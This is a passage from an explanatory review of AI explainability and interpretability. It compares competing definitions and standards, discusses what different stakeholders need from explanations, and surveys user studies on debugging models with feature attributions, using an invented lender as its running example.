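| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Interpretable: a human can understand it | Interpretable to people who can do the arithmetic | Interpretable to people who know what the average applicant has to do with it |
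| Rudin | Interpretable: people can follow the model itself. Explainable: someone accounts for it afterwards | Interpretable | An explanation that nobody needs |
| Lipton | Interpretability includes both transparency and post-hoc methods | Transparent | Post-hoc, or transparency-based for Preece and colleagues if they come from the weights |
| Paterakis and colleagues | Interpretability: how. Explainability: why | Interpretability | Explainability |
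| NIST, in the Risk Management Framework | Explainability: how. Interpretability: why | Explainability | Interpretability |
| *XAI Handbook* | Explanation: a process. Interpretation: the meaning a person assigns | Part of what needs explaining | The output of an explanation, which the applicant then interprets |

### Why the definitions differ

Much of the disagreement arises because authors apply the words to different things. Rudin is describing models, Lipton is describing ways of studying them, and the Handbook's "interpretation" is something that happens in a person's head. Some of their claims therefore only seem to contradict each other. For example, the lender's formula can be interpretable in Rudin's sense even if most of the lender's customers misinterpret it.

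Definitions also differ on whether the property depends on the audience. Rudin's usage suggests that a model is either interpretable or not, regardless of who is using it. But hardly anyone could follow a formula with three thousand inputs, even if it has the same structure as a formula with three. Afroogh and colleagues deal with this by treating opacity as relative to a person. A model can be a black box to its developers, to specialists in the subject or to the public, but not necessarily to all three.

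"How" and "why" are less helpful than they seem for distinguishing the two terms, because "why did the lender refuse me?" has several good answers. One is that the applicant scored 0 and the pass mark is 3. Others are that the applicant had missed one more payment than average, that the lender would have said yes with one fewer missed payment, and that people who miss payments have tended not to repay their loans. The first answer also answers "how did the lender decide?", which may be why two groups of authors assigned the question words in opposite ways. Paterakis and colleagues' definitions also overlap, since they define interpretability partly as the ability to explain a model's behaviour and explainability partly as giving interpretable explanations.

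Some of the variation is historical. Preece and colleagues observe that "explanation" was the usual word in the days of expert systems, and that "interpretability" became more common once researchers turned to neural networks. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began a large programme called "explainable AI". According to Afroogh and colleagues, the programme brought post-hoc methods such as LIME into the mainstream under that label, while inherently interpretable models became an afterthought. If they are right, the programme did as much as any theory of explanation to link "explainable" with "post-hoc".

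### Do different communities mean different things?

Preece and colleagues attribute the confusion to four communities that ask "why?" of an AI system for different reasons. Developers, who build applications, use both "explainability" and "interpretability" and mostly want help with testing and debugging. Theorists want to understand how neural networks work, and tend to say "interpretability". Ethicists want assurance that a system is fair and that somebody is accountable for it, and they sometimes say "intelligibility" or "legibility" instead. This group includes lawyers, journalists, economists and politicians as well as computer scientists. Users, who write very little of the literature, need to decide whether to act on an output or to justify having acted on it. One person can belong to several communities, such as a criminologist who builds a predictive tool for their own research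 and worries about its effect on society.

Preece and colleagues link these interests to software engineering's distinction between verification, which checks that you are "building the system right", and validation, which checks that you are "building the right system". At the lender, a developer doing verification would check that the software subtracts 3 points for each missed payment. An ethicist doing validation would ask whether the lender ought to treat missed payments that way. Preece and colleagues suggest that developers and theorists lean towards verification, and so towards explanations of a model's inner workings, while users and ethicists care more about what the system does and get more from post-hoc explanations, though they admit that they may be overgeneralising.

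The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence took evidence from a large number of experts and found that their terminology "varied widely". Witnesses spoke of transparency, interpretability and explainability, sometimes interchangeably. The committee used "intelligibility" instead, which added another term to those already in use.

The argument explains quite well why a lawyer and an engineer might misunderstand each other. But it rests on the authors' familiarity with these communities, several of which they say they belong to, and not on a count of who uses which word. It also doesn't explain why Rudin, Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim disagree, since they are all machine learning researchers.

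A term's meaning can broaden even when it starts out fairly precise, as happened with "mechanistic". Afroogh and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to identify how a network's components, such as neurons and layers, work together to produce its predictions. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, in *Mechanistic?* (2024), distinguish four uses of the word. The strictest requires a causal claim about the model, while a broader technical use covers any study of a model's internals. People also use "mechanistic" for the work of a particular research community, whatever its methods, and some now use it for interpretability research in general.

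Anthropic researchers found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and their work fits both technical uses of "mechanistic". They studied the model's internals by reading the texts that activated the feature, and they tested a causal claim by changing the feature's strength and checking what the model then wrote. A paper that stopped after the first step could still be called mechanistic, so a reader has to look at the experiments to learn whether anyone tested causes. In their glossary, Afroogh and colleagues distinguish attempts at explanation, which are for end users, from attempts at interpretation, which aim to find out how a model works, yet they describe mechanistic interpretability as a kind of explanation attempt.

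### Evidence from recommendation systems

Differences between communities don't fully explain the inconsistency, because it also appears within a single narrow field. In *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, reviewed research papers on the explainability and interpretability of recommendation systems, which suggest films, products or news stories. It found that researchers described the two properties in different ways and did not clearly distinguish between them.

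CSET sorted the descriptions into four kinds. Some relied on other principles, such as by defining explainability in terms of transparency, which is also a broad term. Some focused on the system's technical implementation. Some said its purpose was to provide a rationale for recommendations, and some described the outcomes that an explainable system should lead to. For example, a film service might tell a viewer that it recommended a film "because you watched three westerns". An author focused on implementation could call the service explainable because the software computes the message from the viewer's history. An author focused on outcomes would have to find out whether viewers choose better films, or trust the service more, after reading it.

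That difference affects how a researcher would show that a system is explainable. CSET separates tests of correctness, which check whether researchers built the system to their own specification, from tests of effectiveness, which check whether it works as intended in the real world. The lender would test correctness by confirming that the attributions add up to −5, and effectiveness by finding out whether refused applicants who receive them know what to do next. The attributions could easily add up correctly and still leave applicants unsure what to do.

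The papers strongly favoured tests of correctness. *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards* (Werner, 2025) gives CSET's figures, which show that 88% of the papers used case studies and 63% used comparisons with other systems. Both methods mainly check whether a system functions as designed. Only 19% surveyed users, and 4% used operational evaluations, which test a system in use. The totals exceed 100% because papers combined several approaches. Loose definitions are probably not the main cause of this imbalance, since studies with real users are slow and expensive however the terms are defined. But loose definitions do make the imbalance easier to overlook, because a paper can define "explainable" in a way that lets a case study without users support the claim.

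CSET's *Key Takeaways* summary cautions that more work is needed to tell whether these results apply to other research areas. Recommendation is a fairly low-stakes use of AI, and researchers in medicine or credit may take more care. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that people in the same specialism will understand each other.

### Do the standards settle it?

Two prominent standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, have tried to settle the terminology. In September 2025, they published a technical specification on the subject, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025). They acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and choose "explainability" as the umbrella term. They call a system explainable if "a given human audience" can understand the reasons for what the system does.

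ISO/IEC's definition of explainability, like Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, includes the audience. The lender's formula and its attributions can both contribute to explainability, for different audiences. ISO/IEC note that some groups call this concept "interpretability" and use "explainability" for something else, but choose not to make that kind of distinction themselves.

ISO/IEC still use "interpretability", however. They define "intrinsic interpretability" as the property of a model whose decision process is held in an intelligible form, and add that a process held in millions of parameters does not usually qualify. This is close to Rudin's sense of the word. They also define "interpretation" as the result of a person's understanding, which is close to the Handbook's sense. But they define "explanation" as a result too, whereas the Handbook defines it as a process, so ISO/IEC use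 "explanation" for what Dembinsky and colleagues call an "explanans".

The ISO/IEC specification handles "black box" better, by separating two senses in which people use the term. It calls a system a closed box if outsiders can obtain only its outputs, and an opaque box if it lacks intrinsic interpretability. If the lender kept its formula secret, it would have a closed box that was not opaque. Publishing every parameter of a neural network would keep it from being a closed box but do almost nothing to make it less opaque.

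The ISO/IEC definitions don't require an explanation to be faithful to the system's inner workings. The "reasons" in their definition can be either rationales or justifications. A rationale identifies something that affected the system's decision, while a justification only has to be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it affected it. Suppose the lender's software rejects anyone under 18 before it calculates a score, and a 17-year-old applies who would also have scored below 3. "Your score was too low" is a justification for the refusal, so it counts as an explanation even though the software refused because of age. The applicant might spend months improving the score and still be refused. ISO/IEC allow this because they expect end users to get more from an explanation they can understand and act on, even if it is less faithful.

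NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is stricter. Under its four principles, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, the intended audience should be able to understand that explanation, the explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output, and the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for. The message about the low score would fail the third principle. The fourth concerns whether a system should give an answer at all, which is not really explanation as most other authors use the word.

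NIST's two documents are hard to reconcile. The 2021 report gives four principles that make a system explainable, and one of them is that the audience understands the explanation. The 2023 Risk Management Framework uses "explainability" for a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output in context. So whether a loan applicant understands a refusal is part of explainability in the report but mostly part of interpretability in the framework. NIST is now revising the framework. On an earlier project page, *AI Research* (2020), NIST promised a guide to what it called the "complex entanglement of terminology" in AI, but it no longer updates the page.

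ISO/IEC and NIST come closest to agreement on transparency. ISO/IEC defines it as communicating appropriate information about a system to the people concerned, and NIST defines it as the extent to which such information is available to people who interact with the system. ISO/IEC excludes transparency from explainability. Both definitions are much broader than Lipton's. A lender that published its data sources, error rates and design choices but kept its formula secret could be fairly transparent by either definition but not at all transparent in Lipton's sense.

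A company can get some benefit from using the ISO/IEC vocabulary consistently. But ISO standards are voluntary, and in this one ISO/IEC say they want to help people meet regulatory requirements "labelled one way or another", which assumes that lawmakers will keep using different words.

### Is one vocabulary worth having?

Rules and contracts provide the best argument for a shared vocabulary. A public agency might ask suppliers for an "interpretable" system to assess benefit claims. A supplier who follows Rudin could offer a short formula, one who follows Lipton could offer a neural network with LIME attached, and one who follows NIST could offer a network with a plain description of why it made each recommendation. All of them could truthfully claim to meet the requirement, so the agency would have no grounds for rejecting any of them. CSET similarly warns that policies for safe AI may not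 be effective if researchers understand and measure explainability differently.

Even an agreed definition would be of limited help to the agency. If it wrote the ISO/IEC definition into the contract, it would still have to say which "given human audience" it meant and what that audience should be able to do, because the claimant, the caseworker and the auditor would each need something different. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* argues more generally that meeting the goals of explainability in one domain will often not satisfy those of another. Once the agency has specified the people and the task, it has stated most of what it wanted the word to convey.

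In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and its relatives have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that in many cases people want interpretability only as a means to justify a decision or prevent discrimination. Treating interpretability itself as the problem narrows the search for solutions, because there are other possible means to those ends. If the worry is that a lender discriminates, for example, the lender could compare its approval rates for different groups without explaining any decision. Krishnan recommends discussing the ends directly where possible.

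Doshi-Velez and Kim agree that many systems need no explanation, either because mistakes do little harm or because people have tested the system enough in practice to trust it. Sorting letters by postal code is one of their examples. But they argue that explanations become useful when nobody can fully specify the goal. No one can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a fairness test covers only the kinds of unfairness that somebody thought to include. Their example is word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Nobody intended these to contain gender bias, and people noticed it only afterwards.

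This answers Krishnan's argument for some purposes but not others. A lender who wants to know whether its approval rates differ between men and women can measure them, and an explanation adds little to the measurement. A lender looking for problems it has not thought of has nothing definite to measure, and examining how the model works is one of the few options it has. But this case for inspecting models does not depend on the word "interpretability", and Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves want researchers to judge explanations by their results on real tasks, such as finding errors or reducing discrimination.

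AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a workflow that would satisfy both sides. Researchers choose explanation methods to suit a particular application, then compare them with alternatives that involve no explanation. Krishnan's suspicion was correct in that case if people do the task just as well without the explanation. If they do better with it, the explanation was useful, whichever of the table's seven definitions it meets.

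Even when a request states its purpose, people still need technical terms to specify whether an explanation covers one output or the whole model, whether it was produced after training, and whether it matches what the model does. The field agrees much more on these narrower terms. ISO/IEC's definitions of "local", "global" and "post hoc" would surprise very few of the researchers cited in this section, though Preece and colleagues might disagree with Lipton about a borderline method. The benefits agency could leave out both contested words and ask that caseworkers who read a local explanation catch at least a certain share of the system's wrong recommendations, and more than caseworkers who see only the recommendation. Unlike the original request, this would set a test that a supplier could fail.

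## Who needs an explanation, and how does the need decide its form?

An organisation that wants useful explanations has to decide who will read them and what those readers will do next. Researchers usually start with readers' roles, but they have also sorted readers by what they know and want, the questions they ask and what they hope to gain.

### Six roles around one system

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that whether a system is interpretable depends on the person. They define six roles by how people relate to a particular system. Creators own or build it. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions based on those outputs. Decision-subjects are affected by those decisions, data-subjects are people whose personal data trained the system, and examiners audit or investigate it. Preece and colleagues, whose group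 overlaps with theirs, sort people into four communities by their interest in AI generally.

One person can have several roles. Someone who plans a drive with a phone app is its operator, executor and decision-subject. At a lender, the roles are divided among more people. Tomsett and colleagues class the staff who meet customers as operators and their seniors as executors, because the seniors have already set the rules for turning the system's output into a decision.

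People need different explanations depending on their role. A refused applicant may want to know how to get a better score. A past borrower whose record helped train the model never sees an output, so explaining one doesn't help them. They may want to know what would happen if the lender deleted their data. Deletion would not change a neural network until the lender retrained it, but it would immediately change a model that looks up similar past cases. Examiners may need to see the exact explanation the system gave when it made a decision, and to try altered inputs on the system as it was then. Meeting these needs can be very expensive if the model is continuously updating.

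Other lists include more roles. According to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), the transparency standard IEEE P7001 includes bystanders, accident investigators and expert witnesses. *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (2024) points out that researchers have mostly studied developers and end users and largely ignored legal teams and product managers.

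### What role labels miss

A longer list of roles doesn't help if people with the same role need different things. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) gives the example of a medical decision tool whose "end users" include doctors and patients. The doctor wants to compare the output with their clinical judgement and justify a recommendation. The patient wants some confidence that the recommendation is sound, and may have to explain it to their family. "Executor" is no more precise, since the doctor decides what to recommend and the patient decides whether to accept it. Tomsett and colleagues say they debated which of the two was the executor.

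Suresh and colleagues therefore describe what people know separately from what they need. Knowledge can be formal (from study), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. A refused applicant might know no statistics but know for certain, unlike anyone at the lender, that they missed only one payment, not two. A scale from "novice" to "expert" would still put this applicant at the bottom.

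Needs have three levels in this scheme. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and building trust in it. Below these are seven objectives: improving the model, complying with rules, acting on an output, justifying an action, finding out how one's data is used, learning about a subject, and contesting a decision. At the bottom are five tasks:

- judging whether one prediction is reliable
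- detecting mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour
- finding out what information the model uses
- finding out how different factors influence the output
- learning the model's strengths and limitations

Brennen's three examples of use cases each belong to a different level. Building trust is a goal, debugging is an objective and understanding bias is closest to a task. Trust gives a designer little to work with, perhaps because, as a goal, it does not specify what the reader should be able to do. The levels do not match up one to one. For example, detecting discrimination can help an applicant contest a refusal or help a loan officer decide whether to follow the model.

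Suresh and colleagues tested the scheme on 58 papers about interpretability. They found 21 that discussed debugging or improving a model and 21 that discussed justifying actions, but only seven on contesting decisions and six on how people's data is used. These figures measure what researchers write about, so they are weak evidence of what people want. Some of the papers also discussed persuading users, which Suresh and colleagues left out of the scheme because it is a need of the company, not of the person reading the explanation. That is reasonable, but the interviews with practitioners suggest that much explaining is done to persuade users.

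### The question bank

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, describe needs for explanation as questions. They began with the available explanation methods, identified the questions each could be used to answer, and added three categories of descriptive information. The table applies their nine categories to the invented lender.

| Category | A question for the lender | What could answer it |
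|---|---|---|
| Input | What data did you train the model on? | A description of the data |
| Output | What does a score of 0 mean? | A description of the output |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Error rates |
| How | How do you score applications? | The formula, or rules that approximate the model |
| Why | Why did I score 0? | Feature attributions, similar past cases |
| Why not | Why didn't you approve me? | Counterfactuals |
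| What if | What if I earned £5,000 more? | Running the model again (the score would be 1) |
| How to be that | What would get me approved? | Counterfactuals |
| How to still be this | How far could an approved applicant's income fall? | Testing the limits (by £10,000 for the average applicant) |

They then showed the categories to 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM and asked which questions their products' users raised. "Why" questions came up for every product, usually after a surprising result. Surprised users generally want to know why the result they expected did not occur, and many explanation methods do not address this. One participant complained that LIME might attribute a garment's poor predicted sales to its boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would sell.

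Performance repeatedly ranked near the bottom, partly because participants thought users could do little with accuracy figures. Only three of the users' questions were about counterfactual cases, but people may not ask for counterfactual explanations if they have never seen one, and few commercial products offered them.

The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Some of the others were about how the system would change over time or what other people's experience of it had been. The questions came second-hand from designers at a single company, but they show why a user's role alone cannot determine the explanation. The same user might ask about the training data when first adopting a system and ask "why?" months later, when it does something odd. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021)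 describes a procedure based on this idea, in which designers first collect users' questions and then choose methods with engineers.

### What people hope to gain

Langer and others (2021) classify needs by the benefits that people expect. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, report that this review cites over 100 articles and lists 28 desired qualities, such as fairness and confidence, for users, developers, regulators and affected parties. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) includes deployers as a fifth group from the same review. This addition is useful because deployers and affected people may want quite different things. In an example from *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), a deployer wants to know whether the system will reduce costs, while affected people want to know whether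 it discriminates.

Hoffman and colleagues describe the review's list as a collection of researchers' speculations. Their own study gives the full account of the interviews behind the Stakeholder Playbook, conducted with 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. Hoffman and colleagues expected all 18 to want explanations, and better ones than they were getting, but only three explicitly said they wanted explanations of how the AI works.

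The researchers also found that people in different groups sometimes needed the same explanation. Legal and contracting professionals, for instance, could have similar needs because neither group knew much computer science. The 2021 preprint *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems* calls the concept of a "stakeholder" misleading because so many participants had several roles.

Participants asked about the data more often than about the inner workings of the AI. Many wanted to try the system on different inputs or talk to the people who built it, and one had learned more from YouTube than from any official explanation. Some people may find contact with a developer more useful than a better chart. XAITK's *Stakeholder Playbook* accordingly lists each group's requirements for both explanations and access to information.

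These findings are good evidence that needs vary within a role, but a much weaker guide to any particular role, because the 18 participants were spread over so many roles that each had very few people. All had postgraduate degrees, and the researchers recruited them for their experience of building or using such systems, not of being subject to one.

### The same explanation, read differently

Two people who ask the same question may understand the answer differently. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on an AI course with 83 online workers who knew nothing about AI or programming. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots making identical moves across a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. One robot gave reasons in ordinary language, one only announced each move, and one displayed unlabelled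 numbers. The numbers were the software's estimates of how good each available move was, and did not show why one move was better than another.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities and explained their rankings. On all five, the students preferred the robot that gave reasons. They found the announcements easier to understand than the numbers but thought the robot with the numbers was more intelligent than the one with announcements. The other group preferred announcements to numbers on every quality except intelligence, for which the researchers detected no preference among the robots.

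Both groups trusted the numbers too much, but for different reasons. Many students assumed that a sound algorithm produced the numbers, and thought they could use them for debugging without knowing what they meant. Some online workers took their confusion as a sign of the robot's intelligence. One wrote that they could not understand the output and so "deemed it to be intelligent".

These results are a reason to doubt that raw numbers are safe to give to technical readers. The study is limited, though, because the groups were similar in age and level of education but may have differed in ways besides their knowledge of AI, and participants gave impressions without having to use the explanations for anything. The most popular robot's reasons came from a separate program that produces plausible, human-sounding rationales, so its popularity is not evidence that its explanations were faithful.

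### Who, what and how

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, propose a procedure for designing an explanation in three steps.

The first step is to decide who the explanation is for and note what this person knows about the subject and about AI, and what they are trying to do. Dhar and colleagues distinguish between developers, operators (such as doctors and bankers), validators (such as auditors) and subjects (such as patients and customers).

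The second step is to decide **what** to explain, which involves four choices:

- whether to explain one output or the model's general behaviour
- whether to relate inputs to outputs or to trace the model's internal workings
- whether to use a method that needs access to those workings
- how much time and computing power to spend

LIME may need hundreds of model runs, which a developer can wait for more easily than a bank clerk with a customer at the desk.

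The third step is to decide **how** to present the result, as numbers, pictures, text or an interactive tool. These can be combined.

Their worked example is an imagined hospital model that estimates the risk that a patient with heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days. The explanation is for a busy clinician who knows a lot about medicine and little about AI. They choose SHAP because the clinician needs an explanation of one patient's result and the hospital has little computing power to spare. They present its output as a bar chart, led by a recent emergency admission (+0.24), low sodium (+0.18) and high blood pressure (+0.15), and add a one-sentence summary. The summary repeats the first two factors but gives multiple earlier readmissions as the third, instead of high blood pressure. This does no harm in an invented case, but in a real hospital a clinician who read only the summary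 would get a different explanation from one who read the chart.

The procedure is more useful for raising questions than for answering them. Dhar and colleagues call their matches between readers and methods starting points, and the matches are somewhat inconsistent. In their table they recommend interactive tools for operators and subjects, but in their text they recommend them for developers, validators and skilled operators. They also did not test the hospital design on clinicians. They do point out that their first step, choosing the clinician as the reader, excludes the patient and does not distinguish a senior cardiologist from an overworked junior doctor.

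### Four readers at the lender

The procedure gives quite different results for four people with an interest in the lender's formula.

The developer wants to find faults. Suppose a customer who earns £30,000 a year mistakenly enters a month's pay, £2,500. The attribution for income falls from 0 to −5.5, close to the lowest value it can take. A developer who saw several refusals like this would have good reason to check the application form.

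The bias auditor needs to compare groups. Suppose two groups have the same incomes and payment records, but members of one have lived at their current addresses for an average of four years and members of the other for an average of one. The second group will score 3 points lower on average, the equivalent of a missed payment, even though group membership is not in the formula. No explanation of a single refusal would reveal this. The auditor also needs to know who belongs to which group, and that information is not in the model.

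What the loan officer needs from an explanation depends on their authority. An officer who can refer a case to someone more senior needs to know whether the refusal looks wrong. One who can only pass on the decision, as in Tomsett and colleagues' loan scenario, needs an accurate account of it to give the customer.

The refused applicant might want to get approved next time or to contest the decision now. A counterfactual helps them get approved next time if they can act on it. They can't undo a missed payment, but another year at the same address and a £10,000 rise would bring the score to 3. To contest the decision, they can start by checking the inputs. If the lender's record shows two missed payments and there was only one, the correct score is 3 and the lender should have approved the loan.

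| Reader | Question asked | Scope | Method | Form | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How does the model score people, and where does it go wrong? | Global, then local for odd cases | The formula, with attributions for suspicious cases | Numbers, in a tool for changing the inputs | The developer finds the fault, and fixing it removes the errors |
| Bias auditor | Do some groups do worse, and which inputs account for it? | Global, divided by group | Approval rates and average attributions for each group | A report that another auditor can reproduce | The auditor finds real disparities and their source, without false alarms |
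| Loan officer | Should I refer this refusal to someone senior? | Local | The inputs used, with attributions relative to the average applicant | A small chart on the usual screen | The officer refers wrong refusals and leaves correct ones alone |
| Refused applicant | Why did you refuse me, and what can I do? | Local | The inputs used and several counterfactuals | A letter in plain language | The applicant corrects an error, or makes a change that leads to approval |

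The Partnership on AI warns that an explanation is hard to evaluate without knowing who it is for and what they want to achieve, so the last column depends on the first two. None of the entries in that column requires the reader to like the explanation. If the lender replaced its formula with a neural network, the developer's row would change most, while the applicant could still get counterfactuals. The stakes matter too. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that society demands much more from explanations in credit scoring than in targeted advertising.

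### Can one explanation serve several people?

One solution is to build a separate explanation for each reader. Hoffman and colleagues describe an IBM loan demonstration with different screens for the bank customer, the loan officer and the data scientist. Another is to build one explanation in layers and let readers stop when they know enough. The lender could start with the letter and its counterfactuals, then give the inputs and attributions, then the formula and pass mark, and finally the training data and error rates.

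Layered explanations suit people whose needs vary. Of the 18 participants in Hoffman and colleagues' study, 11 said that they or others sometimes needed the technical details. Four said that they or others did not, and at least two participants said both.

But layers only help when readers want the same question answered in different amounts of detail. The auditor's question about groups is a different question from "why did you refuse me?", so the lender would need a second explanation, covering the model's overall behaviour. The layers also have to make sense together. The lender would have to explain, for instance, why £15,000 more income would secure the loan when the attribution for income is only −1.

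### Where needs conflict

Readers want explanations to be both complete and short. Five of Hoffman and colleagues' participants said the explanations they got were always at the wrong level of detail. In the 2020 interviews by Liao and colleagues, one participant said that extra explanation interfered with smooth integration into doctors' work, which the doctors cared about most. Layers reduce this conflict but don't remove it, because many people will read only the first layer, and somebody has to decide what goes in it. A letter that mentioned only the missed payment would be simple and true, but it would leave out the other routes to approval.

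Most of Habiba and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that disclosure can also conflict with privacy and security. Tomsett and colleagues suggest giving each role a different level of access, which could also protect a company's intellectual property. The risk to a lender from applicants gaming its system depends on the input. Applicants who learn that missed payments lower their score by 3 points can pay on time, which is what the lender wants, but those who learn that each year at an address adds a point might lie about when they moved in. Yet the address is also the input that the auditor in the example most needs to examine.

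Giving people access according to their role would let the auditor see everything and the applicant see less, so the applicant would have to rely on the auditor to notice problems. Dhar and colleagues object to this kind of inequality because the people with the most at stake often get vague explanations that help them comply with a decision but not challenge it.

Deleting data creates a conflict between past borrowers and auditors. A borrower may want the lender to delete their record and retrain the model without it, but an auditor investigating an old refusal needs the model as it was at the time. If the lender keeps the old version, it also keeps whatever that version learned from the borrower's record, but without that version the auditor may be unable to test why the applicant was refused.

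## Do explanations help developers find and fix faults?

The interview studies found that engineers use explanations more than anyone else, mostly for debugging. Debugging is one of the easier uses to test, because a researcher can plant a fault in a model and count how many people find it.

### The steps of debugging

A developer who debugs a model notices a failure, forms a hypothesis about its cause, checks the hypothesis, changes the data or the model, and tests again. Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with a neural network trained on past loans, and accidentally includes the loan reference number as an input. One branch, whose reference numbers all began with 9, happened to make a lot of bad loans. The network learns this spurious correlation and refuses applicants whose number begins with 9.

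The lender may not notice for a long time, because the pattern also holds in other loans from the same branches and years, and the network scores well when tested on them. The lender finds out when a new branch starts issuing numbers that begin with 9 and its good customers complain. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains that nothing in ordinary training stops a model from relying on such a cue, and that the model can then do arbitrarily badly on data where the cue no longer works. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) calls these faults "right for the wrong reasons".

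Explanations become useful at this point. If attributions for a few of the surprising refusals rank the reference number among the most influential inputs, the developer can hypothesize that the network relies on it. The developer can check this by changing the number's first digit and running the network again. This handmade counterfactual is better evidence than the attributions because it tests the network directly.

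| Step | Explanations that can help | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a failure | Usually none, unless someone happens to inspect an affected case | Error rates on new data, complaints |
| Form a hypothesis | Attributions, influential training examples, features inside the model | Knowledge of the subject, and the right cases to look at |
| Check it | Counterfactuals, tests for a named concept | Inputs with and without the suspected cause |
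| Change the data or model | Influential examples that point to bad records, lists of inputs to remove | Access to the data, and the means to retrain |
| Test again | The same explanations, to see whether the cause has gone | New data in which the old pattern does not hold |

The alternative is ordinary error analysis, in which a developer collects the model's mistakes, sorts them into groups and compares error rates. It would probably have worked here too, since counting wrong refusals by branch would have pointed to the new branch. An explanation method therefore has to lead developers to faults sooner or more often than these simpler checks do.

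### Wolves and huskies

Ribeiro and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration that explanations help. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, and "husky" otherwise.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which marked the parts of each image that contributed to the prediction,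 and answered again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the design favoured the explanations. The fault was visible, easy to name and present throughout the training data. Nearly half of the students had already suspected it from the two mistakes. The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, and it did not test whether explanations would also have lowered trust in a sound classifier.

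Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments with text are less famous but closer to real debugging. They used online posts about Christianity and atheism, in which header information and authors' names reveal a post's category. A classifier trained on the original posts scored 94.0% on test posts from the same collection but only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% on the test posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone who compared only the scores on the test posts would have chosen the worse classifier. Workers recruited online, who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning, were good at choosing the better one from explanations of six predictions.

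Other workers then tried to repair the worse classifier. They read ten explanations at a time and marked words that had nothing to do with religion, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in all, the classifiers did much better on the web pages. They improved more when software chose posts covering the classifier's most important words than when it chose posts at random.

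This is good evidence that explanations can help people form a hypothesis about a fault and repair it, provided they can see at a glance which inputs are irrelevant. The main alternative is testing. The researchers could tell that the first classifier was worse because they had collected web pages to test it on. The workers needed explanations because they did not have that data.

More recent work applies the same kind of repair to concepts instead of words. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) concerns models that predict concepts a person can recognise and base their answer on them. In six sessions, computer science graduate students marked for possible removal the concepts they thought were spurious.

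### Faults that nobody suspects

A real developer does not know in advance whether a model is faulty, or how. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault in image classifiers and checked which ones showed up in feature attributions. For the first fault, they put every bird in the training set against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained model labelled the backgrounds alone correctly 97% of the time, and the attributions highlighted the background.

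Attributions were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels on 10% of the training images and compared the attributions for those images with attributions from a model trained on the correct labels. The similarity scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical, so the heat maps would have given a developer little evidence of the wrong labels. Some attribution methods also produced the same heat maps after the researchers reset the model's later layers to untrained values, which makes those methods useless for finding damage in those layers.

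Next, 54 people took the role of quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. When the model relied on backgrounds, most participants noticed that the attributions highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the three attribution methods, and some people still recommended it. Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels because its predictions were wrong, which they could see without any attributions.

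The follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), concentrated on faults the user does not suspect. The researchers trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, for example by pasting the tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag, pattern or blur to other images changed its answer to the category paired with it in training more than 85% of the time.

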